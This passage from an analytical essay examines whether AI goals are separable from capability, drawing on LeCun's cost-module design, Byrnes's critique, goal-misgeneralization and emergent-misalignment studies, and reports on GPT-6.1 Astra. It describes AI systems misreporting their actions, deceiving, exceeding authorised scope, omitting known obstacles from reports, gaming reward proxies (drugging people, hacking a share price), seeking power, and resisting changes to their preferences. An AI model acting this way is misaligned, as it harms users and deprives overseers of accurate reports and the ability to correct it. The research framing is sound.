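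LeCun thinks many of his modules have counterparts in the mammalian brain. He compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala and other structures involved in reward, and the critic to part of the prefrontal cortex. Byrnes treats the amygdala as part of the learned system, but both describe a fixed source of motives that trains a learned one, and the learned one guides a planner that has a world model. LeCun says that machines of this type will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions".

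### Putting in a different objective

This design is the clearest available support for the second premise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, and the system learns a state's value only by reaching it. In LeCun's design, engineers know the cost function, so the machine can apply it to states it has predicted but not reached. A machine never rewarded for avoiding children could start avoiding them as soon as someone added a term for this to the cost function.

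LeCun also hypothesizes that a world model trained for one environment would serve many tasks there "with minor changes", and that sharing one model would need less data and computation than learning a separate one for each skill. By contrast, *Orthogonality is expensive* predicts that systems that can take any goal will need extra resources, though LeCun has in mind a range of useful tasks and not every possible goal.

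However, some of what the machine has learned would still reflect the old objective. The critic learns from stored episodes. For a past state, it looks up the intrinsic cost that followed some time later and adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its own prediction. If engineers replace the intrinsic cost, everything the critic has learned to predict is still about the old one. LeCun also wants the machine to turn plans it has worked out slowly into quick reactions, which it can carry out without consulting the world model or the cost. A robot that had practised walking past children would keep doing so by reflex until it retrained. Even in a machine built to keep the objective separate, then, a new objective takes full effect immediately only where the machine plans its actions and those plans don't depend on the critic.

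The everyday tasks that people set would be outside the fixed component, which holds only the basic drives. LeCun's configurator gives the machine a subgoal mainly by adjusting the critic, for example so that it measures how far the world is from a state in which a nut is on a screw. He wants this division because complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". Even simple adjustments could be harmful, since giving the knife term a weight of zero has the same effect as deleting it.

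### What the mathematics allows

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (André Barreto and colleagues, 2017) describes successor features, a method that shows more exactly what a machine can keep when its goal changes. As in the example of the three plans, a goal is a list of weights, w. Here the weights apply to a list of measurable features of each state, φ (phi), and the reward in a state is the weighted sum φ · w.

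An agent cares about later rewards too, but usually discounts them. If γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, a reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full amount. The value of a policy, meaning a way of behaving, is the total it can expect:

value = expected sum of γᵗ (φₜ · w)

Because the weights are the same at every step, they can come outside the sum:

value = (expected sum of γᵗ φₜ) · w = ψ · w

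The successor features, ψ (psi), are the discounted amounts of each feature that the policy will produce. They depend on the world and the policy but don't include the goal. An agent that has learned ψ can therefore evaluate the policy for a new goal with one multiplication per feature.

Suppose a landowner can run a factory, which makes eight paperclips a year for three years, or plant a wood, which yields no trees in the first year, eight in the second and sixteen in the third. With a discount factor γ of one half, the factory's successor features are 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 paperclips and no trees, and the wood's are no paperclips and 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 trees. A landowner who wants only paperclips should run the factory, which scores 14 to the wood's 0, while one who values a tree at two paperclips should plant the wood, which scores 16 to the factory's 14. Both choices use the same successor features,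 so neither landowner has to learn anything new about factories or woods.

This theorem establishes a narrow version of the second premise. The successor features belong to policies the agent already has. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the agent's estimates are accurate, it can combine these policies and do at least as well on the new goal as the best of them, but a good policy for the new goal may be unlike any it has learned. The reward must also be a weighted sum of the features, which excludes some ordinary goals. A landowner who wants a hundred paperclips and no more can't express this goal by weighting the number of paperclips, because any positive weight makes the hundred-and-first as desirable as the first. She needs an extra feature that indicates whether there are a hundred yet.

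Meta Motivo, a system from Meta that controls a simulated human body, uses a related method on a much harder problem. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni et al., 2025) describes how the system trains in simulation, with recordings of human movement but no particular task. A user can then write a new reward function, such as one for moving at a certain speed with an arm raised. The system applies the function to a sample of states, uses the results to calculate which of its behaviours to use, and acts without further training. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it was competitive with methods trained on each task separately. It struggled with tasks far from the recordings, such as moving along the ground.

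So an engineered agent can accept objectives that nobody had in mind during its training, although these are goals for a body in a simulator. It can't pursue a distinction that its features leave out, as with the frogs missing from the machine's model of the pond. LeCun's design doesn't restrict the cost to a weighted sum of measurements, but it has a similar limit because its world model is supposed to discard details it can't predict. Meta AI gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on the trees by the road. A machine with such a model would drive better for ignoring the leaves, but a cost function that uses only the model's output couldn't give it a goal that depends on their positions.

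### A judge that doesn't understand the case

A machine that can represent a goal also needs some way to detect when the goal has been reached. Hawkins tells his tiger story as a dialogue between the neocortex and the old brain, and it is easy to follow because the old brain understands the word "tiger". A real evaluating component would receive only a pattern of activity from the learned part of the system, and something would have to link that pattern to danger.

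Byrnes calls this component the Judge and has tried to work out what engineers should put in it. If the Judge were an intelligent system that understood the world, it would presumably need motives of its own, which someone would have to install. So he supposes it is a fairly simple program written by people. Such a program can record that one pattern is good and another bad, but it can't determine what either pattern means.

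The Judge can still spread value from ends to means, as it must for the robot on Mars to assign value to lubricants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the colony is worth 100 and nine-tenths of the value passes back at each step. The oxygen machine is then worth 90, the gear 81 and the lubricant about 73. The Judge can spread value this way without any knowledge of chemistry, because it only has to detect which patterns the learned part of the system connects with patterns it has already marked as good.

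But something has to set the first number. Byrnes asks what code would make the Judge give 100 to a Mars colony, and says he doesn't know. People can write code for things that are easy to measure, so he imagines a machine that runs a company with a Judge that approves only of a higher share price. The machine makes good business decisions for a year or two while learning how to break into the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. Most people would see the danger in maximising a share price, but he argues more generally that any rule simple enough for the Judge will only approximate what the designers want, and that a capable machine pursuing an approximation may behave very differently from one pursuing the real thing. AI safety researchers call this mismatch outer misalignment.

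The values that spread backward can also diverge from the rule they started from, which is called inner misalignment. If a ship brings the Mars robot sealed gears that need no oil, the lubricant becomes useless, but the robot still values it at 73 until experience corrects the error. A robot that planned everything through an accurate world model would notice at once, but LeCun's machine has a critic so that it doesn't have to simulate everything. Byrnes's example of this in people is Hawkins, who wants the neocortex to thwart the old brain yet sees little danger that a machine's learned values might thwart whatever its engineers put in.

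One reader suggested that the Judge could be a complicated neural network trained only to recognise patterns, and so have no motives of its own. Byrnes agreed, but wondered what the training examples would be, and whether anyone could collect 5,000 cases of a machine accepting correction properly and 5,000 of a machine failing to. The suggestion does answer the worry about a regress of judges, because a network can recognise things well without wanting anything. It replaces the problem of writing a rule with the problem of choosing examples, which is often easier but still has to be solved.

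### Guardrails as instincts

LeCun said more clearly what he would put in the component when he replied in August 2025 to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that keeping very intelligent machines permanently subservient would not work. He wanted researchers to make them care for people instead, as a mother cares for a child.

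LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been advocating for years. He had already called it "Objective-Driven AI" in a set of slides (LeCun, 2023). Engineers would build the machine so that it could act only to achieve the goals it was given, subject to guardrails. The guardrails he listed were subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. According to The Decoder, he said these hard-coded goals would be the AI equivalent of the instincts and drives of animals and humans.

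He and Hinton disagree about whether machines should act as servants or mothers to humans, but they agree that somebody has to build the motive in. On this view, AI will be safe because it has the right drives, which is a considerable change of emphasis from the argument that it will be safe because it has none.

LeCun's guardrails also have an advantage over an ordinary safety device, because they are in the cost function and so are part of what the machine wants. Byrnes considers a module that blocks a machine from copying its own code, and expects that a much cleverer machine that wanted to copy itself would find a way round it. A machine with LeCun's guardrails has no more reason to get round them than a person who hates cruelty has to get round that hatred, as long as the cost term correctly identifies harm to people.

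The condition "correctly" is harder to meet for some drives than for others. A robot can measure how far away a person is, how fast its arm is moving and whether it is holding a knife, so the rule about knives is plausible engineering. No sensor detects empathy or subservience. LeCun added that parental instincts also lead people and other animals to protect helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. He meant this to be encouraging, and it is in one way, since it suggests that a crude trigger can produce more kindness than it was selected for. But it also shows that an innate trigger responds to cues whether or not the response serves its original purpose, as when an instinct selected for the care of offspring leads people to care for kittens. If a machine's triggers miss their target, there is no particular reason to expect the resulting behaviour to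 be something we like.

LeCun has since returned to the planning side of the design in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He said that one can specify a desired state of the world and let the machine work out a sequence of actions that leads to it. Manyika pointed out that search presupposes an objective, and that in science we often don't know what the objective is. LeCun answered by describing curiosity. The machine should estimate how reliable its predictions are and act where it is uncertain, as babies in highchairs do when they drop toys to see them fall. Curiosity is unusually well suited to a simple component, because the component needs an estimate of the machine's uncertainty regardless of what the uncertainty is about. Concern for people can't work like that, because it has to be about people in particular. On that subject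 LeCun said that AI systems would be like research assistants and that "we will still be their boss", which describes the arrangement he expects but doesn't explain what would maintain it.

### Byrnes's critique

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) examined the design two years before the exchange with Hinton. Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how an intelligent machine would work, which makes him a better critic of the design than most. In *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023), he says the biggest source of his disagreement with LeCun about risk is probably LeCun's belief that he knows, in outline, how to build a subservient AI of human ability.

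Byrnes first objects to the selfish drives on LeCun's list. A machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to ensure it can always recharge without anyone's permission. One that dislikes pain or boredom has similar reasons to get control of its situation. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not be enough, because the machine may need curiosity to work at all, and because even a wish to design a better solar cell can give it reasons to seek power. Treating the machine well would not necessarily help either. People with hunger, pain and curiosity can be excellent colleagues, but they generally have other motives as well, and a sociopath who is treated kindly may be kind in return only while it benefits him.

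The friendly drives are a concrete case of the question of what a component can hold. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how someone might code them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame out of ten on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether they are joyful, whether they are praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the scores, with pain given a negative weight. Then they freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

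The robot could strap people into beds and keep them on drips of morphine and heroin, so that in their delirium they thank it for not turning off the supply. It could then get full marks, because it would be interacting with people who seem happy and praise it, and nobody would be in pain. It might also find that films of happy people score well, start making its own, and discover that certain odd textures in the picture score better than any real person does. Byrnes claims only that nobody has given a good reason to think something like this wouldn't happen, not that these exact things would.

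The frozen network and the critic share a weakness of learned judgements, which tend to be less reliable for cases unlike the training examples. Planning makes this worse because a planner searches for whatever scores best. Suppose the cost module rates a terrible plan as excellent once in every 100,000 plans. A machine that picked plans at random would almost never pick one of these. A machine that compares a million plans will find about ten, and it will choose one of them if they score higher than the plans that are actually good. A better planner searches more widely and so finds more of these errors.

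One reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's own representations, not raw video. LeCun does describe it that way, and Byrnes allowed that this might make one of the problems less severe. But it creates another problem, because the world model's representations change as it learns, while the intrinsic cost that reads them stays fixed. A pattern that meant "a person is in pain" in the first year might mean something else by the third. Another reader proposed having the world model change slowly enough for the rest of the system, and the people watching it, to keep up, and thought that its higher levels might need to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. A system that couldn't revise its understanding for that long would be much less useful.

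A fuller reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests adding an "Altruism Controller" that would monitor how much friendly and selfish drives contribute to each plan, and make the machine reconsider if the selfish share were unusually large. This is a sensible safeguard for a machine whose selfish drives might outweigh its friendly ones. It doesn't help if the friendly drives are themselves mistaken, because the plan with the heroin drips would look extremely altruistic. The post admits that the controller could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could change anything, including the supposedly unchangeable intrinsic cost. A commenter replied that they would have no idea what code to write even if they had to satisfy only one human judge.

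In LeCun's defence, his paper is a vision of a research programme and treats every part of the machine briefly. Byrnes anticipates this defence and compares the paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that leaves for later how to make it care about humans. He grants that a brain-like machine could probably be kind, since kind people exist, but adds that kindness might depend on growing up in a human body, among other humans, at human speed. His critique shows that making the objective a separate component leaves unsolved the hard problem of getting the machine to care about humans, and nothing in LeCun's published list of guardrails solves it yet. This falls short of showing that LeCun's design must produce a dangerous machine.

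### Are crude goals easier to install?

A fixed component can hold any goal that a rule can score from what the world model represents. Such goals include battery charge, distance from people, a company's share price, a count of paperclips reported by a factory, and how wrong the machine's last prediction was. These are varied enough to support the second premise of the reversal argument, and most are nothing like any animal's drives. The design gives less support to the claim that an AI could have "almost any goal", because justice, human welfare and even a finished Mars colony don't come with rules that a simple program could apply.

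Bostrom was right to suspect that crude goals are easier to install than the ones designers want. But a goal's crudeness doesn't determine whether it is good or bad. Keeping a room at 20 degrees is crude and harmless, while a wish that everyone should live by the customs of a medieval guild would be as hard to write down as a wish that everyone should flourish. Crude goals are also not always as simple as they sound. A machine whose objective is to maximize a camera's count of paperclips may find it easier to fool the camera than to make paperclips, just as the robot with the friendly drives made films. An engineer who wanted the universe full of real paperclips would have some of the same difficulties as one who wanted people to be happy. A measurement is easy to install, but a clever machine may pursue it in ways that nobody intended.

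The possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis holds in the engineered case, since equally good planners could have very different cost functions. The no-extra-cost reading holds for the thinking a machine does once it has its goal, which is all Yudkowsky's paperclip argument covers. It fails if the difficulty of getting the goal into the machine also counts, but this doesn't help LeCun, because his goals are harder to put in.

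Better world models might narrow the gap. A system that has learned from human writing and video already represents pain, consent and embarrassment in some detail, and engineers could try to connect the objective to those concepts instead of describing them from scratch. One of Byrnes's readers proposed an approach like this, in which a network trained on videos of human body language would rate how a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes considered such training ordinary good practice but not a solution, because a planner would still search for situations that the network gets wrong. That seems right for a planner that searches hard enough. Still, using learned concepts could make goals close to human concerns easier to install than equally complicated alien ones, because people have written so much more about human concerns. It would also make the objective less of a separate component,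 because its meaning would then lie in the part of the machine that learns, as it already does in systems that don't consult a separate objective when they run.

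## What follows when the objective only shapes training?

Most AI systems in use today have nothing like LeCun's cost module. A large language model is a network with billions of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine its output. During training, software scores the network's outputs and adjusts the parameters slightly so that similar outputs would score better. Engineers call the score a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. After training, the developers keep the parameters and usually switch off the scoring, so the finished model answers questions without calculating a loss or reward.

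If such a model has goals, they are in the same parameters that store its knowledge of French and chemistry. This counts against the reversal argument's first premise, that motives come from a separate component. The scoring rule is separate from the network it trains, but it is no longer present when people use the network.

### Where the analogy with drives fails

| | Mammal | Language model |
|---|---|---|
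| When the signal acts | Throughout life | During training, and usually not afterwards |
| Where it comes from | Innate circuits inside the brain | Software outside the network |
| Effect of changing it in an adult or a finished model | Some wants change at once | None until training resumes |
| Goals learned from other people | Many, alongside innate rewards | Most of them at first, from human text |

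An animal learns and acts at the same time. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that when a system's training has a cut-off, feedback shapes what the system aims for up to that point. Afterwards, the system only chooses actions. The circuits that evaluate salt were still active in the rats in the salt experiment, so the rats approached a lever they had always avoided. But if an engineer reversed a language model's reward function the day after training ended, the model would behave as before.

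A user can immediately change what a language model does by giving it a different instruction. In this respect, an instruction resembles the rat's salt shortage more than the reward function does. But the model follows instructions only because it was trained to, and that training also determined which instructions it refuses and how literally it interprets the rest.

A person's wants grow out of innate rewards, whereas a language model absorbs many of its values from human text, as Heylighen argues. The model can imitate kindness or ambition without first being rewarded for either.

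A trained network most resembles the learned parts of an adult brain with the innate parts disconnected. Like those learned parts, it can keep the goals it has learned.

### Reward as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that a system trained with rewards doesn't have to want reward. In his example, you go out for pizza with friends, and the taste sets off a reward in your brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward unless you were thinking about your brain's reward circuits at the time.

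He applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does and could press it itself. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy, which a robot that cares about tidying has no reason to want.

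Turner argues that training which selects for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success yet produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

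Turner restricts the argument to methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without having it plan towards the reward. Some other methods, such as value iteration, make reward the goal. In value iteration, the computer keeps a table of how good every situation is and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If a huge reward lies on the far side of the world, an agent following the table will eventually go there. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. LeCun's machine is also an exception, because it would score every plan with its cost function.

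Language models are a harder case because a model that has read about reinforcement learning already has a concept of reward before that training begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner noted that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. His forecast that reward won't become the main goal of advanced systems is therefore less secure than his underlying point that writing a reward function is not the same as writing a goal.

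### Same skills, wrong target

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had already shown in simple video games that the goal an agent learns can differ from the one it was rewarded for. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent still skillfully avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

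A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a network scores each direction by adding a term for the coin and a term for the right-hand end. Each term is the strength of a cue multiplied by a parameter that starts at zero. The coin is small, so its cue has strength 1, while the direction of the right-hand end is easy to detect, so its cue has strength 2. The standard training method raises each parameter in proportion to the strength of its cue, so after some training the parameter might be 1 for the coin and 2 for the right-hand end.

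In training, both cues point right. Going right scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the agent gets its reward every time. If the coin is on the left, going left scores 1 and going right scores 4, so the agent goes right. The reward function is correct throughout, but in training it gives 10 points both to an agent that wants the coin and to one that wants the exit, so it cannot favour either.

The same thing happened in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, but it learned to pursue keys for their own sake. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected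 all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) extends the idea from reinforcement learning to any kind of training. It also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which separates a wrong goal from incompetence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that greater competence can make matters worse, because a better model of the world lets a planner with a biased idea of what is rewarding pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

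These experiments give modest support to the premise that motives can vary while capability stays intact. An agent that heads for the exit needs nearly the same skills as one that heads for the coin. However, the two goals are very similar, and some readers may doubt that running to the right is a goal rather than a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a measure of whether behaviour looks more like pursuing some reward than following a fixed routine, but they calculated it explicitly only in a small grid world.

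The CoinRun agent also did not store its goal in one place. Its actor chose its moves and its critic estimated future reward, and the two learned different stand-ins for the coin. The actor moved right, while the critic assigned high value to a location. If even this small system lacked one consistent goal, a search for the goal component of a large network may also fail.

There is also encouraging evidence for developers. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent was far more likely to pursue it. A little variety in training can fix the problem, provided somebody realises in advance which two things need separating. That is easy with a coin and a wall, but harder when the intended goal is honesty and the model could instead learn to say whatever the person scoring the answer will believe.

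### The side effects of narrow training

Researchers can also test how separate a model's values are by changing one part of its conduct and seeing what else changes. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on computer code with security flaws could make it give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", an effect called emergent misalignment (as recounted in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*).

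If the models kept their abilities, this would be good evidence that conduct and capability can vary separately, but the evidence that they did is incomplete. Some of the bad answers from models trained on insecure code were incoherent, which suggests that the training had damaged more than their values. Later researchers avoided this incoherence by training models on bad advice about other subjects, such as risky investments. But coherence is a weak test of capability, since a model could give fluent bad advice after losing some of its skill at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues had other models grade answers for coherence, alignment and harmlessness, none of which measures skill.

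Zhang and colleagues mostly used 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and fine-tuned them on several kinds of narrow data. Two of the datasets contained the same chemistry questions, one with the most upvoted human answers and the other with the most downvoted. Both made the models more misaligned on general questions, though the downvoted answers had a larger effect. So even apparently good answers to chemistry questions can undo some of a model's earlier training.

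In most cases, the better a model learned its narrow task, the worse it behaved elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also varied how fast a model learned from risky financial advice at different stages of training, looking for a version that learned the bad advice equally well but behaved noticeably better on other questions. They found none, though they used only one narrow dataset, so other methods might still succeed. But if a model's goals were a separate list, one would expect to be able to change the entry for finance without changing the rest.

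These side effects may occur because the new training overwrites the safety training, returning the model to what it learned from text. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the misaligned models with the original model before it was trained to act as an assistant. On 320 questions designed to elicit harmful answers, the scores of six of the seven misaligned models were correlated with the original model's. The average correlation was only 0.30, which means the original model's scores account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation between questions. Reverting to earlier behaviour therefore explains at most part of the side effects.

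Similarities between questions may also partly explain why fine-tuning on some questions changes a model's answers to others. A network represents each question as a pattern of internal activity. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the patterns for its training questions and for unrelated test questions in similar directions. The patterns before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well the model later behaved. A model that learns to respond badly to one question may therefore respond badly to others that it represents similarly.

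Emergent misalignment could be evidence for a goal component, but the effect is too uneven for that component to be a simple switch. If training on bad financial advice makes a model behave worse in every area, perhaps the training has shifted one general disposition from helpful towards harmful. Some researchers explain the effect in terms of personas, the kinds of character a model has learned to imitate from text. A shared persona would be something like a common source of motives. However, average harmlessness scores on individual questions can range from 73 to 99, and different narrow datasets affect different questions. Nobody has shown how to adjust whatever the models share without affecting what they do elsewhere.

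Language models may also mix up different values. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tests whether they confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. The experimenters described 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, at four levels of grammatical correctness. They asked models to rate the 68 sentences from −10 to +10 for morality and, separately, for grammar. A model that separates the two should give a kind act the same moral rating however badly the sentence is written. The paper reports that some models conflate different kinds of good. If so, engineers trying to change only a model's moral standards might also change its judgement of grammar.

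### Do the values of capable models converge?

The orthogonality thesis would look less plausible if systems' values converged as they became more intelligent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer.

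They then gave each outcome an average value μ (mu) for the model and a variance σ² (sigma squared), which measures how much that value fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ (phi) uses the bell-shaped normal curve to convert a difference into a probability. If x averages 1, y averages 0, and both have a variance of one half, the expression in brackets is 1 and the model is expected to choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of values predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the model's preferences are consistent.

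Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot and the parrot to the kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle. The researchers also estimated models' values from their internal activity, and the estimates were better for larger models. The values must therefore be in the network in some form, but in the same patterns of activity that the model uses for everything else.

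The values of different models also became more alike as capability rose. This is evidence against the idea that goals and intelligence vary independently among the systems people build. It's much weaker evidence that intelligence itself produces particular values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learn from overlapping text, so their shared values may come from that text rather than from their intelligence.

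Part of the convergence may also come from measurement. Weaker models answer less consistently, and noisy answers make any two models look less similar than they are. Suppose the true values of two models have a correlation of 0.9. If half the variation in each model's measured values is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.45. If only 5 per cent is noise, it will be about 0.86. The models would appear to converge even though their true values had not changed.

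Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's values. They used language models to simulate an assembly of citizens, with profiles drawn from United States census data, and fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the assembly's preferences. Agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The share of open-ended questions in which the model chose the outcome it valued most fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent, so it lost some of the consistency between its values and its choices but kept most of it. The experiment didn't test general ability, and the new preferences were human ones that overlapped heavily with the old. Still, the result suggests that the values on which models converge are not fixed.

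More capable models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. This offers some support for expecting AI to be benign, and it fits Heylighen's view that models absorb decent values from human writing. But more capable models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Both results come from asking models to choose between two sentences. Even the largest models chose their highest-valued outcome only a little over 60 per cent of the time when they could answer freely, so their stated preferences are an imperfect guide to their behaviour.

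### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

Comparing a developer's successive models is a rougher test of whether conduct improves with capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and better at staying within the limits of its tasks. OpenAI credited changes throughout training, from the choice of text to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

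On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. However, it was more capable at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

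OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

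OpenAI reported better conduct in one version, worse conduct in the next, and roughly level conduct with one new fault in the version after that. GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the hope that each gain in capability brings better conduct. One case can't show how often capability improves without conduct improving. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, but that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not identify the evaluations in the original report. The tests also measured conduct, not final goals. A model might exceed its authority because it has a goal its users don't share, or because it pursues the task they gave it too aggressively.

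The case also suggests that conduct and capability are not entirely separate. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to train a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. The persistence that made the model more useful may also have led it to exceed that scope. If so, good conduct is harder to achieve in training, even though a persistent model that respects its limits is possible.

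Later tests may be harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz argues that tests will become more misleading as this continues, so steady scores may conceal worse conduct. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be further evidence that a model can be capable without behaving well, but tests tend to miss this kind of evidence.

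### Goals without a goal component

The orthogonality thesis can hold without a removable goal component, as the example of chess and suicide chess illustrated. It is enough that a second network, trained differently, could be equally capable and have the other goal. The CoinRun agents and the altered Llama model are limited evidence that this is possible, but they don't show that it is possible for almost any goal. A network whose only goal had always been to make paperclips would be a much harder test.

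The side effects of fine-tuning are further reason to doubt that every goal is equally easy to train into a capable system. Training on human text makes goals close to human ones more likely, so the likelihood reading is more plausible if it means only that trained systems will have some goals their developers would reject than if it means that their goals will be drawn at random from all possible goals.

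Mazeika and colleagues found examples of such values in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Its choices between lives in different countries implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, though the model might deny any such preference if asked directly. It's hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI chose this ratio. It presumably emerged from text and training that nobody had checked for such a preference.

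This is a problem for LeCun and Zador's assurance that AI can serve "whatever goals we set for it". An engineer could read the objective in LeCun's cost module, even if it was a poor one. Language model developers choose the text, the examples and the scoring rule, and then have to find out what goals resulted. The scoring rule may also be distorted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A company that wants well-informed customers might reward long answers because it thinks length helps, and end up with a model that gives long answers even when short ones would inform people better.

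Skeptics could reasonably reply that developers can influence a system a great deal without a separate goal component. Varying the position of the coin helped, fine-tuning brought a model closer to an assembly's preferences, and OpenAI says that it made GPT-6 Astra better aligned. These examples support the view that people can make capable systems behave well, but that view is about how good their methods are, and they can check it only by testing the systems they have made. When GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, OpenAI had no faulty goal to remove and replace. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to look for the cause, keep the same underlying model, and use more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

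## Do the skeptics' own premises undermine their conclusion?

If intelligence and motives are separate, a brilliant machine can lack any wish to rule, just as it can lack any wish to help. The skeptics' claim that AI will have no urge to dominate by default is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which even helps defend it. Anyone who believed that intelligence always brings certain values would have to show that a love of power was not among them. LeCun, Zador, Hawkins and Pinker don't have to, because they think intelligence brings no values at all. Their other conclusions are harder to defend.

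### Goals that people choose

LeCun and Zador also assure readers that AI can serve whatever goals people set for it. But if goals are separate from intelligence, a machine's intelligence won't correct a badly chosen goal. Safety then depends on choosing good goals and getting them into the machine, and both are difficult. Bengio says today's AIs have goals "that we did not put in" (World Economic Forum, 2026). He compares training an AI to raising a baby tiger, whose keeper chooses its experiences but doesn't know whether it will grow up friendly or dangerous.

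LeCun's best reply is that people needn't get the objective right the first time. In the 2019 exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces, he pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it unremarkable that bad side effects had emerged and people had corrected them, as they do with laws and contracts.

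Both descriptions seem fair. Facebook could correct its mistake because its software could not resist the correction, so LeCun's reply works as long as more capable machines cannot resist correction either. Bengio added that more powerful agents can more easily exploit gaps between what an objective rewards and what people want. Each mistake also does more harm and leaves less time to react.

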